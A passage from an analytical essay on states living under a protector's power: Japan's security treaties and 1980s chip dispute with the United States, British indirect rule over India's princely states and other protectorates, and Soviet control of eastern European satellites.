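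Hoshiro also points out that military spending exceeded 2% of GDP only under Yoshida and in the first part of his successor's term, and later settled at around 1%. This is weaker evidence against the doctrine than it looks, because about half of the money under Yoshida went towards the cost of American forces. Japan's own forces probably didn't cost much more than the later 1%.

His doubts about whether low defence spending caused Japan's rapid growth are better founded. In the 1960s the economy grew by about 10% a year, and Japan invested roughly a third of its output. If it had spent 4% of GDP on defence instead of 1% and taken the whole difference from investment, investment would have fallen by about a tenth. If growth had fallen in proportion, to 9% a year, the economy would have been about 9% smaller after ten years. That is a real loss, but Japan would still have grown faster than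 almost any other country. The estimate leaves out American markets and technology, which may have mattered more.

### The treaty of 1951

Yoshida signed a security treaty with the United States in San Francisco on 8 September 1951, the same day as the peace treaty. The *Security Treaty Between Japan and the United States of America* (1951), available in "The World and Japan" Database, is about a page long, and most of it favours the United States.

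Under Article 1, Japan granted the United States the right to keep land, air and sea forces "in and about Japan". These forces "may be utilized" for peace in the Far East and for Japan's security against armed attack. The United States could therefore use Japanese bases in a war that did not concern Japan. But because of the word "may", it had no firm duty to defend Japan, and the preamble states only that it was "presently willing" to keep some forces there.

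The same article allowed American forces to help put down large-scale riots in Japan if the Japanese government expressly asked for help and an outside power had instigated the riots or intervened in them. But a frightened government could easily have blamed Moscow or Beijing for a riot against its own policies.

An earlier American draft, published by the U.S. State Department, limited the forces to defending Japan against attack. It denied them any authority to intervene in Japan's internal affairs, but specified that help against riots would not count as intervention. The signed treaty omitted both restrictions and kept the provision for help against riots.

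Japan could not give a third country bases or transit rights without American consent, and it could not end the treaty on its own. Unlike Finland's treaty with Moscow, this one had no expiry date. It would expire only when Japan and the United States both thought that other arrangements had made the area safe.

Japan's consent to all this was weak, because the alternative to signing was continued occupation.

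### The revision of 1960 and the return of Okinawa

Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi obtained a better treaty in January 1960. The United States now had to act if anyone attacked territory under Japanese administration, while Japan had no duty to defend American territory. The new treaty dropped the clause on riots and the American veto over bases for other countries. After ten years, either side could end the treaty with one year's notice.

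In notes exchanged on the day of signing, which "The World and Japan" Database reproduces, the two governments agreed to consult before the United States made major changes in the deployment or equipment of its forces in Japan, or used Japanese bases for combat not in Japan's defence. President Eisenhower also assured Kishi that he did not intend to act against Japan's wishes on these matters. But the United States has never formally asked for such a consultation, even during the Vietnam War. Japanese officials reasoned that ships and planes leaving for Vietnam were only moving elsewhere and would get their combat orders later.

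The improved treaty set off the worst political crisis of the post-war years. In May 1960 Kishi had police carry opposition members out of the way and pushed the treaty through parliament. Huge crowds protested, many of them afraid that the bases would drag Japan into a war, and Eisenhower cancelled a visit. Kishi resigned, but the treaty stayed in force.

The security treaty did not yet cover Okinawa, the southern islands that the United States continued to govern after 1952. American officers could take farmland there for bases and store nuclear weapons without consulting the Japanese government. When the islands returned to Japan on 15 May 1972, their people came under the Japanese constitution, and the treaty applied there on the same terms as elsewhere, including the requirement of prior consultation.

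The American bases remained, and they are concentrated in Okinawa, which has 0.6% of Japan's land but about 70% of the area that American forces use exclusively. In a 2019 referendum, about 72% of Okinawans who voted opposed the landfill for a new Marine airfield, but the national government continued the work. Japanese governments can tolerate the burdens of protection partly because most of their voters don't live next to a base.

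### Refusing an army, following on China

John Foster Dulles, the American negotiator, pressed Yoshida in January 1951 to rearm on a large scale. Yoshida wrote in his memoirs that he called this neither possible nor desirable, and historians accepted his account for decades. Documents that emerged in the 1990s show that he made concessions. Hoshiro recounts that Yoshida secretly agreed to a force of 50,000 without telling even the leaders of his own party. In October 1953 the Americans asked for 345,000 troops, the Japanese offered 180,000, and they never agreed on a number. The new administration in Washington had already decided not to increase the pressure, but the Japanese did not know that.

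Japan still got most of what it wanted. It built a much smaller army than the Americans had demanded and did not send soldiers to fight in Korea or Vietnam, although Yoshida secretly sent minesweepers to Korea during the occupation, and one crew member died there. Yoshida had bargaining power because Washington wanted both the bases and a stable conservative government, and it could have lost either by pushing rearmament on an unwilling public.

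Japan also ran its own industrial policy. For decades the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) helped keep foreign chip makers out while Japanese firms caught up. *Market Access and International Competition* (1986) simulated the rivalry between American and Japanese makers of an early memory chip from 1978 to 1983, and found that a protected home market gave the Japanese firms a crucial advantage. That finding depends on the assumptions of a model adjusted to fit the period. Still, if the United States had been able to dictate Japan's economic policy, it would probably not have allowed such protection against American companies.

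Japan had much less freedom in its policy toward China. In December 1951 Dulles needed the Senate to approve the peace treaty, and many senators wanted a guarantee that Japan would not recognise the communist government in Beijing. He drafted a letter for Yoshida to send him, in which Japan promised to make peace with the Nationalist government on Taiwan instead. Yoshida signed it, although he was critical of American policy and thought Japan might draw China away from the communist side. Japanese companies traded with the mainland anyway, and by the mid-1960s Japan was China's largest trading partner.

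In July 1971, President Nixon announced that he would go to Beijing, and gave Tokyo almost no warning. Japan had followed American policy on China for twenty years and had no say when it changed. Japan recognised Beijing in September 1972, more than six years before the United States did.

Japan also gave up some of its power to try American servicemen for crimes committed in Japan. Under a 1952 agreement, only American military courts could try them, even for crimes against Japanese civilians. Since 1953, Japan has had the first right to try most offences committed off duty, and the United States has had the first right to try those committed on duty. But Japanese officials privately promised to use their right only in cases of real importance to Japan. In 1957 an American soldier shot dead a woman who was collecting spent cartridges on a firing range. The US Army claimed that he was on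 duty, but the US government handed him over after an outcry, and a Japanese court gave him a suspended sentence.

Dependence also damaged honesty in Japan's domestic politics, as it did in Finland. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō declared that Japan would not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. In 2010 a panel appointed by the foreign minister found that earlier governments had tacitly let American ships bring them into port without prior consultation. Satō had also signed a secret minute with Nixon in 1969 that would let the United States bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency. The panel doubted that the minute bound his successors. But for decades Japanese ministers had told parliament things about nuclear weapons that they knew or suspected were untrue.

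### The semiconductor dispute

At the end of the 1970s, American firms had over 60% of the world chip market and Japanese firms had less than 30%. By mid-1985 each had about 45%. Japan gained most in DRAMs, the memory chips that hold data while a computer is working. Its share of that market rose from under 30% in 1978 to 75% in 1986, according to *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996). When computer sales slowed, the price of one common DRAM fell from $31 to $3 in little more than a year, and most American firms that sold DRAMs stopped selling them.

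On 14 June 1985 America's Semiconductor Industry Association asked the government to act under section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. It complained that American firms had 83% of the chip market at home and 55% in Europe, but only 11% in Japan. Ten days later Micron, a small chip maker in Idaho, accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. Three larger companies filed a similar complaint about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. In December the Commerce Department opened a dumping case, the first it had ever started without a complaint from industry.

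The complaint that Japan kept foreign chips out of its market was weak. Irwin, who worked for the president's economic advisers at the time, writes that the association identified past barriers but no current ones. The biggest Japanese chip makers were also the biggest buyers and made many chips for themselves, as IBM did in the United States. The dumping cases were more dangerous for Japan. The Commerce Department calculated preliminary margins of up to 188% for EPROMs and 109% for DRAMs, and Japan's exporters could expect duties on that scale unless their government settled. In May 1986 the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 for action if talks failed. An American negotiator told the Japanese, apparently as a bluff, that the US cabinet was ready to retaliate.

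The United States and Japan reached agreement on 30 July 1986 and signed it on 2 September. Every quarter, the Commerce Department would calculate a minimum American price for each Japanese company's chips, based on the company's production costs. Japan would also monitor its firms' costs and prices in other countries, because American chip makers did not want to lose customers there to cheap Japanese chips. Japan's only public promise on access to its own market was to encourage its firms to buy more foreign chips.

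Japan went further in a secret side letter, in which it recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, and said it considered this achievable. The American side treated the letter as a promise, but the Japanese side denied that it was one. Neither could settle the matter in public because the text was officially secret, although the *Financial Times* had already printed part of it.

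MITI had no legal power to set Japanese companies' prices. It published forecasts that it expected the companies to follow, and in February 1987 it recommended cutting production by 10%. It also used export licences, which existed to keep sensitive technology from communist countries. GATT's *Japan* (1988), a trade panel's report, records that in January 1987 MITI lowered the threshold for requiring a licence from ¥1 million to ¥50,000 per shipment. Applications almost doubled, and some took months.

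Cheap chips still reached buyers through countries without price floors. Irwin repeats stories of traders who bought them in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them into the United States. A car boot supposedly held about 25,000 chips, so a $2 price difference per chip made the trip worth more than $40,000. In March 1987 the CIA lured salesmen for the Japanese company Oki into selling DRAMs too cheaply in Hong Kong, and American officials showed the invoices to Japan's negotiators.

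On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. It was the first such retaliation against Japan since the war. The administration attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market share. It lifted the tariffs for dumping by November but kept the rest until 1991.

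American companies that used chips opposed the price floors. By the end of 1988, DRAM prices had risen so far that IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem organised computer makers against the floors, and the chip makers agreed to drop them. The two governments' June 1991 agreement therefore had no price floors, but it moved the 20% figure into the public text, with a statement that the figure was not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor. Bartl, in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, judged that sanctions would by then have had only a limited effect on Japan.

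| Share | Before the 1986 agreement | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign firms in Japan's chip market | 8.5% in the second quarter of 1986 | 13.4% in early 1991, 20.2% in late 1992 |
| Japanese firms in the world chip market | About 45% in mid-1985 | About 50% in 1988, about 10% in 2019 |
| Japanese firms in the world DRAM market | 75% in 1986 | Behind South Korea by the late 1990s |

### Did the agreement ruin Japan's chip industry?

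The agreement's direct effect on Japanese sales was too small to explain the fall from 50% to 10% of the world market, though many Japanese blame the agreement for it. Foreign firms gained about 12 percentage points of the Japanese market between 1986 and 1992. Japan bought roughly a third of the world's chips at the time, so Japanese firms lost about four points of the world market even if the whole gain came at their expense. Most of the decline also came after the last agreement expired in 1996.

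At first, the price floors made Japanese companies richer. Irwin cites an estimate that the companies earned $1.2 billion in 1988 from a single generation of DRAM. If Japan had refused to sign, its firms would probably have faced dumping duties instead, and the US Treasury would have collected the difference in price.

A more convincing criticism is that the agreement helped South Korea. Samsung was already making DRAMs before 1986, and the price floors did not apply to Korean firms, so they could charge the higher world price and invest the proceeds. Irwin thinks this accelerated their entry. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the yen also roughly doubled against the dollar between September 1985 and the end of 1987, while the Korean won rose much less. The dollar cost of a Japanese chip that took ¥480 to make rose from $2 to $4.

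The market was also shifting from memory chips towards microprocessors. Between 1988 and 1992 sales of memory chips grew by about 7% a year, while sales of microprocessors and similar devices grew by over 20%. American firms such as Intel, which Japanese competition had driven out of DRAM memory chips, were already making the more profitable microprocessors. Japanese firms had less reason to change because they were succeeding in memory chips.

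Japanese chip makers' later choices made things worse. Most of the firms were divisions of large electronics companies, which cut investment in bad years while Samsung kept building. They also kept designing and manufacturing their own chips while much of the industry began to split the two jobs between separate companies. NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses in 1999, and the resulting company, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012. Micron, whose complaint had helped start the dispute, bought it the next year. The agreement probably brought Korean competition forward by a few years, but it did not cause the Japanese firms' poor response to that competition.

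### Did Japan give in because it needed protection?

Unlike the United States, the European Community had no troops in Japan and did not protect it. In October 1986 the Community complained to GATT that Japan's monitoring of prices in other countries, which the United States had demanded, made Europeans pay more for chips. Japan replied that its requests to companies were not legally binding. The GATT panel ruled against Japan, and the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. Consider Revising Microchip Pact* reported that Tokyo then sought talks with both Washington and the Community.

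GATT's members adopted the ruling on 4 May 1988, and Japan announced that it would stop monitoring prices in other countries. Raghavan (1988), in *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But*, complained that the panel had based its ruling on a single article and left larger questions about the cartel open. The Europeans had also opened dumping investigations, and in 1989 they got minimum prices from Japan. A large market and a credible threat of duties were therefore enough for them to obtain price floors, even though they gave Japan no military protection.

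European chipmakers held less than 1% of the Japanese market, and in 1992 they were still asking for a target of 5%. Japan's dependence on American protection might explain why the United States got a target and Europe did not, but American firms also sold more chips that Japanese buyers wanted, and Japan exported far more to the United States than to Europe.

In Irwin's account, the alliance at first protected Japan from trade pressure. In the 1982 talks, the State Department and the National Security Council would not let American negotiators even hint at retaliation. In January 1985, the secretaries of state and defence persuaded Reagan not to demand import targets. Japan's position became much weaker in 1986, when the State Department stopped defending it against this pressure. Irwin describes no American threat to withdraw troops or weaken the alliance.

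The textile dispute of 1969 to 1971 is better evidence for the link. Nixon had promised American textile makers protection from Japanese imports. While negotiating the return of Okinawa, Satō privately agreed to limit exports, but he could not get Japan's textile industry to accept the limits. Washington threatened to impose quotas under a wartime law, and Japan gave way in October 1971. Japanese critics joked that Satō had sold thread to buy rope, a pun on Okinawa, because "nawa" means rope. But Nixon had leverage that Reagan did not, because the United States held the territory Satō wanted.

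Japan also became more willing to refuse American trade demands. Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa rejected new numerical targets at a meeting with President Clinton in February 1994, and Japan refused them again in a dispute over cars the next year. Japan had as many American bases as before, but the Soviet Union had collapsed, so American protection was perhaps worth less. Japanese officials had also learned from experience. Irwin quotes a MITI official who said in 1993 that Japan would "never again negotiate a semiconductor-type arrangement".

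None of this rules out anticipatory compliance, since Japanese ministers may have worried about the alliance in 1986 even though nobody threatened it. But from what is known, fear of losing the American market explains most of what Japan conceded on chips.

### Japan on the six domains

| Domain | What Japan kept | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Political system | Free elections and its own choice of governments | Elections free of secret American money in the 1950s and 1960s |
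| Economic policy | Industrial policy and a home market it could protect for decades | Some control over exports and purchases under threat of tariffs |
| Foreign policy | Unofficial trade with China | Relations with Beijing until 1972 |
| Defence | The size of its own forces, and the right to stay out of American wars | The ability to defend itself alone, and full authority over the bases |
| Public speech | Open criticism of the United States after the occupation | Honest official answers about nuclear weapons |
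| Ability to leave | A right to end the treaty with a year's notice since 1970 | Any right to leave alone before then |

Unlike Finland, which kept control of its defence but lost some freedom of speech at home, Japan gave up some control of its defence and largely kept its freedom of speech. One reason is that vocal opposition at home helped Japanese leaders in Washington, where they could argue that the public would not accept further concessions, whereas anti-Soviet speech in Finland made Kekkonen's dealings with Moscow harder. The United States also cared more about its bases than about what Japanese newspapers wrote.

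The United States tried to influence who governed Japan, as a satellite's patron does, though by gentler means. The State Department acknowledged in 2006 that the CIA had secretly funded conservative politicians and encouraged a split in the Socialist opposition. The conservatives would probably have won anyway, since they kept winning after the payments stopped in the 1960s, but voters could not judge payments they didn't know about.

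Japan differs from a protectorate mainly in its right to leave. Before 1960 its defence looked much like a protectorate's. Since 1970 any Japanese government could have ended the security treaty with the United States, but none has tried. The United States did not punish the Philippines after the Philippine Senate rejected a new base treaty in 1991, which suggests that it would not punish Japan for leaving either. Japan's main difficulty would be defending itself against China, North Korea and Russia, which would require much larger forces and perhaps nuclear weapons.

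### The bargain in 2025 and 2026

The low-spending part of the bargain is ending. In December 2022 Japan decided to raise defence and related spending to 2% of GDP by 2027, and Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, moved the date up to March 2026. Japan's forces also do much more with the Americans than they used to. The Diplomat's *Has Japan's Foreign Policy Gone Beyond the Yoshida Doctrine* (2020) notes that until the 1970s "cooperation" meant little more than keeping the bases running smoothly. But Japan still relies on the United States for nuclear deterrence, and more than 50,000 American troops remain in the country.

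Access to the American market has become much more expensive since 1986, when Japan promised to encourage its companies to buy American chips. In July 2025, after the United States threatened a tariff of 25%, Japan accepted one of 15% on most of its goods and promised $550 billion for projects in the United States, mostly through public loans and guarantees. Under a memorandum signed that September, the American president chooses the projects. Japan can decline to fund one, but the United States may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods. Once Japan has received a set amount from a project, the United States takes 90% of the remaining profit.

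The European Union accepted the same tariff rate five days after Japan, with a looser promise of $600 billion in private investment. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said openly that the deal was also about security and Ukraine. In the 1980s the Europeans could fight Washington over chips as commercial rivals, but by 2025 they too were negotiating trade with a country whose military help they feared losing.

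## How did Britain rule through protected princes?

Britain used indirect rule in India's princely states, governing them through their existing rulers. It controlled the princes' defence and foreign relations and left them to tax, judge and govern their own subjects, with a British official watching. Unlike Japan today, the princes had no right to end British protection.

The Indian States Committee (1929), usually called the Butler Committee, counted 562 princely states and estates. They covered about 598,000 square miles and had nearly 69 million people, which was two-fifths of the area of India (excluding Burma) and more than a fifth of its population. Hyderabad alone had 12.5 million people, while the smallest holdings covered a few acres. Other counts run as high as 680, because in practice a place was a state if Britain treated it as one.

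Britain chose indirect rule largely because it was cheap. A prince's own officials collected his taxes and ran his courts at his expense. Britain's Political Department had fewer than 200 officers, some of whom worked on the frontiers, so the states had at most one officer for every 340,000 people. The saving in staff was smaller than it may appear, because British India, which Britain governed directly, had only about one senior civil servant for every 200,000 people.

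Britain also avoided the cost of conquering and holding territory. *Indirect Rule in the British Empire* argues that later administrators copied the Indian system to expand without the costs of annexation. The rebellion of 1857 showed how dangerous annexation could be. Resentment of recent annexations helped the rebellion spread, while many princes sent troops and supplies to the British. Britain stopped annexing princely states the next year.

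### How it worked in Hyderabad

The system started with a subsidiary alliance, in which a prince paid for British troops that he did not command. In 1798 the Nizam, who ruled Hyderabad, feared his Maratha neighbours, who had defeated him three years earlier. He agreed to dismiss his soldiers led by French officers and pay about 2.4 million rupees a year for a force from the East India Company, which ruled British India until 1858. In 1800 he gave the Company territory instead of the annual payment. The troops protected him from his enemies but made it dangerous for him to defy the Company.

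The cost of troops kept growing. The Nizam fell into debt paying for a second force under British officers, and in 1853 his successor had to place the province of Berar under British administration to cover the cost. Many other states paid tribute, which took as much as 28% of a state's revenue, according to economist Lakshmi Iyer's *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010).

The princes also gave up their foreign relations, and could not make war, negotiate with foreign governments or even write to them. Until the twentieth century they mostly dealt with one another through the British, which is close to the wheel without a rim that Cooley and Nexon describe. Britain stopped keeping the princes apart in 1921, when it set up a Chamber of Princes, but the chamber could only advise and the Nizam stayed away.

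A British official called a Resident lived at the prince's capital and gave him "advice". In the treaty of 1800 the Company declared that it had no concern with the Nizam's relatives, subjects or servants, over whom he had absolute authority. Four years later it pressed him into accepting its candidate for chief minister. In 1820 British officers began supervising his district administration, because farming had declined and people were leaving. The Indian States Committee presented these steps as responses to disorder. The disorder was real, but the cost of the British-officered troops had helped to ruin the state's finances.

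Princes usually took the Resident's advice because he reported to the government that commanded the troops and approved their heirs. An AI system that advises ministers would lack this authority unless a foreign government backed it.

Britain's control over succession gave it influence over each new ruler. In 1891 it declared that no succession was valid until it had recognised the heir. From 1917 a natural heir in the direct line succeeded as a matter of course, but Britain still decided disputed cases, and adoptions still needed its approval. When the heir was a child, it arranged his education and the government of his state. Princes complained that British administrators had given away their rights during these periods.

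Finally, Britain could remove a ruler for misrule. When it investigated the government of Baroda, in western India, in 1873, the ruler protested that it had no right to do so. The viceroy, who headed the British government in India, replied that British troops kept the ruler in power, so Britain shared responsibility for how he used that power. Two years later, a commission split over whether he had tried to poison the Resident, with its three British members on one side and its three Indian members on the other. Britain deposed him anyway, for misrule, and replaced him with a 12-year-old from another branch of the family. Iyer finds that 21 of the 71 states in her data had a ruler deposed between 1858 and 1947.

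### Paramountcy

Paramountcy was Britain's supremacy over the princely states, including an undefined right to intervene in their internal affairs. The Nizam of Hyderabad challenged it in 1925, when he asked for the return of Berar, a province his father had leased to Britain permanently in 1902. He argued that, except in foreign affairs, he was as independent in Hyderabad as the British were in British India, and he wanted a commission to examine the dispute.

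Lord Reading, the viceroy, refused in a letter of 27 March 1926. He wrote that British supremacy existed independently of treaties, so no prince could negotiate with Britain as an equal. Britain could intervene if a ruler's actions seriously harmed his people or imperial interests. It could also decide disputes between itself and a state, and any court of arbitration could only advise it. The Nizam could not have even an advisory court, because the government in London had already ruled on Berar, which Britain held.

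That August, *Scandal in India*, a newspaper report from Calcutta, described a strong official note that accused the Nizam and his chief officers of corruption and maladministration. He soon had to accept British officials in senior posts. The accusations may well have been true, but he had no independent court where he could contest them.

The princes wanted clearer rules. Hansard (1926) records that weeks before Reading's letter, a minister told the House of Commons he knew of no plan to put the princes' treaties in order. In 1927 a group of princes asked for an inquiry, and Britain appointed the Butler Committee. The princes' lawyers argued that the states had once been sovereign and kept every power they had not agreed to transfer. On this view, Britain had rights only over foreign affairs and security.

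The Indian States Committee disagreed. It pointed out that most of the states had been subordinate to earlier Indian empires, and that Britain had rescued some and created others. Only 40 had treaties. The committee also held that long practice could establish British rights that the treaties did not mention. Its members tried and failed to find a formula covering every use of paramountcy, and concluded that "Paramountcy must remain paramount".

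Their history was a reasonable answer for many small states, but Hyderabad's treaty contained a plain promise. Relying on past practice was also unfair to the weaker side, because whenever a prince gave way to a demand he could not refuse, he created a precedent for the next one. Robert Holland, a senior British official, had admitted in 1919 that Britain had not always sought the rulers' consent and that the process had been partly arbitrary. David Lake's habit of treating long inaction as tacit acceptance has the same weakness.

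The committee left paramountcy undefined because it thought new conditions might require new powers. The vagueness also helped Britain, because princes who could lose their thrones had the same reason as Finland's leaders to concede more than necessary.

### Malaya, the Gulf and Northern Nigeria

Treaties required rulers in the Malay states to follow the advice of a British Resident. Under the Pangkor agreement of 1874, Britain recognised one claimant to the throne of Perak, and in return he accepted a Resident whose advice he had to ask for and act upon in everything except Malay religion and custom. The first Resident, James Birch, tried to take over tax collection, and Malay chiefs had him killed in 1875. Britain sent troops and exiled the sultan. Later Residents were more tactful, but they ran the government. In 1896 Britain joined Perak and three other states in a federation under a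 Resident-General, which left the sultans with even less to decide.

The sheikhs of the Persian Gulf kept much more power. In 1892 the rulers of what is now the United Arab Emirates promised to deal with no government but Britain's and to give territory to no one else. Kuwait made a similar promise in 1899 and Qatar in 1916. Britain mainly wanted to keep rivals away from the sea route to India and, before oil, had little interest in how the sheikhs governed inland. The sheikhs taxed and judged their own subjects, while British courts tried many of the foreigners. But Britain could still remove a ruler. It made Bahrain's ruler hand power to his son in 1923, and in 1966, five years before the emirates became independent, it helped Abu Dhabi's ruling family replace its sheikh with his brother.

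Frederick Lugard, who conquered most of Northern Nigeria between 1900 and 1903, had too few officials to govern it directly. He kept the Muslim emirs who submitted and replaced those who did not. British Residents supervised the emirs, who ran courts and collected taxes that they shared with the colonial government. Unlike the Nizam, the emirs could not appeal to a treaty between sovereigns. Lugard told the leaders of Sokoto that their ancestors had won the right to rule by conquest, and that the British had now won it from them.

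Indirect rule depended on rulers whom people already obeyed. In south-eastern Nigeria many communities had no chiefs, so the British appointed some. These "warrant chiefs" had little standing of their own, and many abused their power. In 1929 fear of a new tax on women set off protests against the chiefs across the region, and police and soldiers killed about 50 women.

### Were people better off under a prince?

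Comparing princely India with British India is difficult because Britain took the better land. The districts it ruled directly get about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, against 1,080 in the former princely states. The formerly British districts also had higher crop yields after independence, but the extra rain could explain this.

To get around this problem, Iyer used the doctrine of lapse. Under this policy, Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, refused to recognise adopted heirs and annexed states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Whether a ruler died without a son in those eight years was largely a matter of chance, so it should have had little to do with the quality of his land.

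In eight states, covering 20 modern districts, the ruler died without an heir, and Britain kept four of these states, with 16 districts. In the other states not yet under direct rule in 1848, it annexed 18 of 161 districts. A death without an heir therefore raised a district's chance of annexation from 11% to 80%. After Iyer allowed for geography, the increase was about 67 percentage points.

She then compared villages in the two groups of districts in 1981 and 1991. Where a ruler had died without an heir, the share of villages with a middle school was 6.1 percentage points lower. But these deaths changed who ruled in only about two-thirds of cases, so the estimated effect of British rule itself is larger, at about 9 points (6.1 ÷ 0.67). This is a large difference, because on average only 25% of villages had a middle school.

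| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of direct British rule |
|---|---|---|
| Villages with a middle school, 1981 and 1991 | 25% | 9 points lower |
| Villages with a good road, 1981 and 1991 | 43% | 20 points lower |
| Villages with a primary health subcentre, 1981 and 1991 | 7.5% | 5 points lower |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births, 1991 | 80 | 27 more |
| People below the poverty line, 1993 | 31.5% | 12 points higher |

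British rule had no significant effect on farm investment or crop yields, so Britain's apparent success in agriculture probably came from choosing good land.

The main weakness is that so much depends on eight states. When Iyer reassigned the deaths at random to see how often chance would produce such a result, the gap in public facilities as a whole was only just significant. It also shrank from 5.1 points to 1.3 when she compared districts within the same modern state. She also looked at rulers who died without heirs after Britain had dropped the policy. Their deaths should have had no effect, and she found no significant effect on six of the seven facilities, but she did find one on primary schools.

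The gaps have since narrowed. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, conclude that the gaps had closed by 2001, and credit Indian programmes that directed money to underserved areas. Their 2001 estimate for middle schools was still 8 points, though no longer statistically significant, so that gap may have closed a little later. By 2011 the estimates for middle schools and roads were close to zero.

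Studies of other outcomes disagree. A brief from the Cato Institute (2021), an American think tank, reports that areas once under direct rule grew about 2% a year more slowly after India's economic reforms began in 1991. Kundu and Vats (2021) find 8–10% less investment in those areas. But Iyer and Weir also cite research finding that directly ruled areas have more private investment, more cooperation among citizens and less inequality of land and caste. None of this work can show how India would have developed without the British, because the British controlled the princes too.

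### Who could remove a bad ruler?

Thomas Munro, a British officer who later governed Madras, thought protection made princes worse rulers. He wrote in 1817 that bad governments in India normally ended in a palace coup, rebellion or foreign conquest, and that British troops prevented all three. A prince who could not be overthrown had less reason to care what his subjects thought.

Britain accepted an obligation to protect princes even against peaceful change. The Indian States Committee held that if a popular movement wanted to replace a prince who had not misgoverned, Britain would have to keep him on his throne and suggest reforms that might satisfy his people. In 1922 Lord Reading also overrode the objections of India's elected assembly and pushed through a law that punished publishers in British India for stirring up disaffection against princes.

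Britain did offer subjects a partial substitute for rebellion, since it could remove a bad ruler itself. Iyer thinks this threat may explain why princely states provided more schools and clinics than British districts. Princes also had more reason to invest because they stayed in office much longer than British district officers, two-thirds of whom had been in their posts for less than a year in 1936. States where Britain had deposed a ruler did no better than British districts. This fits her explanation, but Britain may simply have deposed the worst rulers. Every prince faced the threat of removal, so her data cannot show how princes would have governed without it.

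Britain used the power sparingly. In the ten years before the committee reported, it intervened actively in 18 cases and took away the powers of three rulers. It was more likely to notice disloyalty or bankruptcy than ordinary oppression, because it heard about a state mainly from the Resident and the prince.

Evidence from Sierra Leone, another British protectorate, supports Munro's concern. From 1896 Britain recognised only certain families there as eligible to supply chiefs, who held office for life. In a 2014 study, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Tristan Reed and James Robinson found that places with fewer such families now have less education and worse child health. Chiefs with few rivals apparently had less need to govern well.

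### The princely states on the six domains

| Domain | The prince | His subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Political system | Kept his throne and government, unless Britain removed him | Rarely had a vote that mattered |
| Economic policy | Set his own taxes and budget, but had to give way on railways | Paid more tax per head than people in British India, and often got more schools |
| Foreign policy | Had none | Had none, but received British protection abroad |
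| Defence | Kept small forces, while Britain made the decisions | Were safe from invasion but could not expect to win a revolt |
| Public speech | Could complain to the viceroy | Could say what the prince allowed |
| Ability to leave | Had no right to leave | Had no say in the matter |

More freedom for a prince usually meant more power over his subjects, because few states had a legislature that could restrain him. In 1929, only 30 of the 108 most important states had legislative councils, and most of those could only advise. Some princes used this power well. In 1892, the ruler of Baroda, whom Britain had installed as a boy, introduced compulsory primary education there, 28 years before the British did so in the nearby Central Provinces.

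By the 1920s many princes had come to depend on British protection, even though they resented the interference. They feared that Britain would hand them over to an Indian government answerable to elected politicians, and the Indian States Committee agreed that this should not happen without the princes' consent. The committee had refused to hear associations that claimed to speak for the princes' subjects because the subjects' grievances were outside its terms of reference. It accepted only written statements from them.

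## How much could the Soviet satellite states decide for themselves?

Moscow's satellites in eastern Europe were Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. Like India's princes, their communist rulers could usually count on a foreign army to protect them from their own people. Britain had let the princes govern much as they liked, but the Soviet Union required that a communist party rule alone, the state own industry, and planners decide what to produce.

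### How Moscow kept control

Moscow controlled the satellite states mainly through their ruling parties. Party leaders needed Moscow's approval but did not have to win free elections, and a department of the Soviet party's Central Committee managed relations with them. Under Stalin, Soviet advisers worked inside the satellites' ministries, armies and security police. A Soviet marshal, Konstantin Rokossovsky, was Poland's defence minister from 1949 to 1956. Most of the advisers later left, but the security services continued to work closely with the KGB.

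The Warsaw Pact, founded in 1955, placed the satellites' armies under a joint command that a Soviet officer always headed. Soviet troops also had bases in East Germany, Poland and Hungary, and in Czechoslovakia from 1968.

Trade gave Moscow a less drastic way to apply pressure. Keith Crane's *Soviet Economic Policy Towards Eastern Europe* (1988) describes the Soviet Union as the satellites' main export market and main supplier of oil, gas and raw materials. Soviet officials reportedly cut deliveries to a satellite, or delayed signing contracts for its goods, when its policies displeased them.

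### Hungary and Czechoslovakia

The satellites learned by trial what they could not do, since nobody had given them a list. In October 1956 an uprising in Hungary brought Imre Nagy, a reforming communist, to power. He readmitted other parties to government on 30 October, and on 1 November he announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Soviet troops began crushing the revolution on 4 November and killed some 2,500 Hungarians. Nagy took refuge in the Yugoslav embassy. According to a translator's note published by World History Commons, he left on 22 November after Soviet and Hungarian officials promised not to harm him, and KGB troops arrested him at once. Hungary's new government hanged him in 1958.

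The Soviet leaders decided to invade Hungary on 31 October 1956, the day before Imre Nagy announced that it would leave the Warsaw Pact. The invasion is usually taken to show that no satellite could leave the Pact, but Nagy had already ended one-party rule when the decision was made, and that may have been enough to prompt it.

Czechoslovakia is a clearer test, because its leaders promised to stay in the Pact and its allies still invaded over the party's loss of control at home. Alexander Dubček became party leader in January 1968, ended censorship and allowed open political debate. In July five allied parties wrote to his party that reactionary forces were attacking it and the foundations of socialism, according to TASS's *The Warsaw Letter* (1968). Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded on the night of 20 August, with East German support. Dubček lost his post the following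 April, and his successor restored censorship.

### The Brezhnev Doctrine

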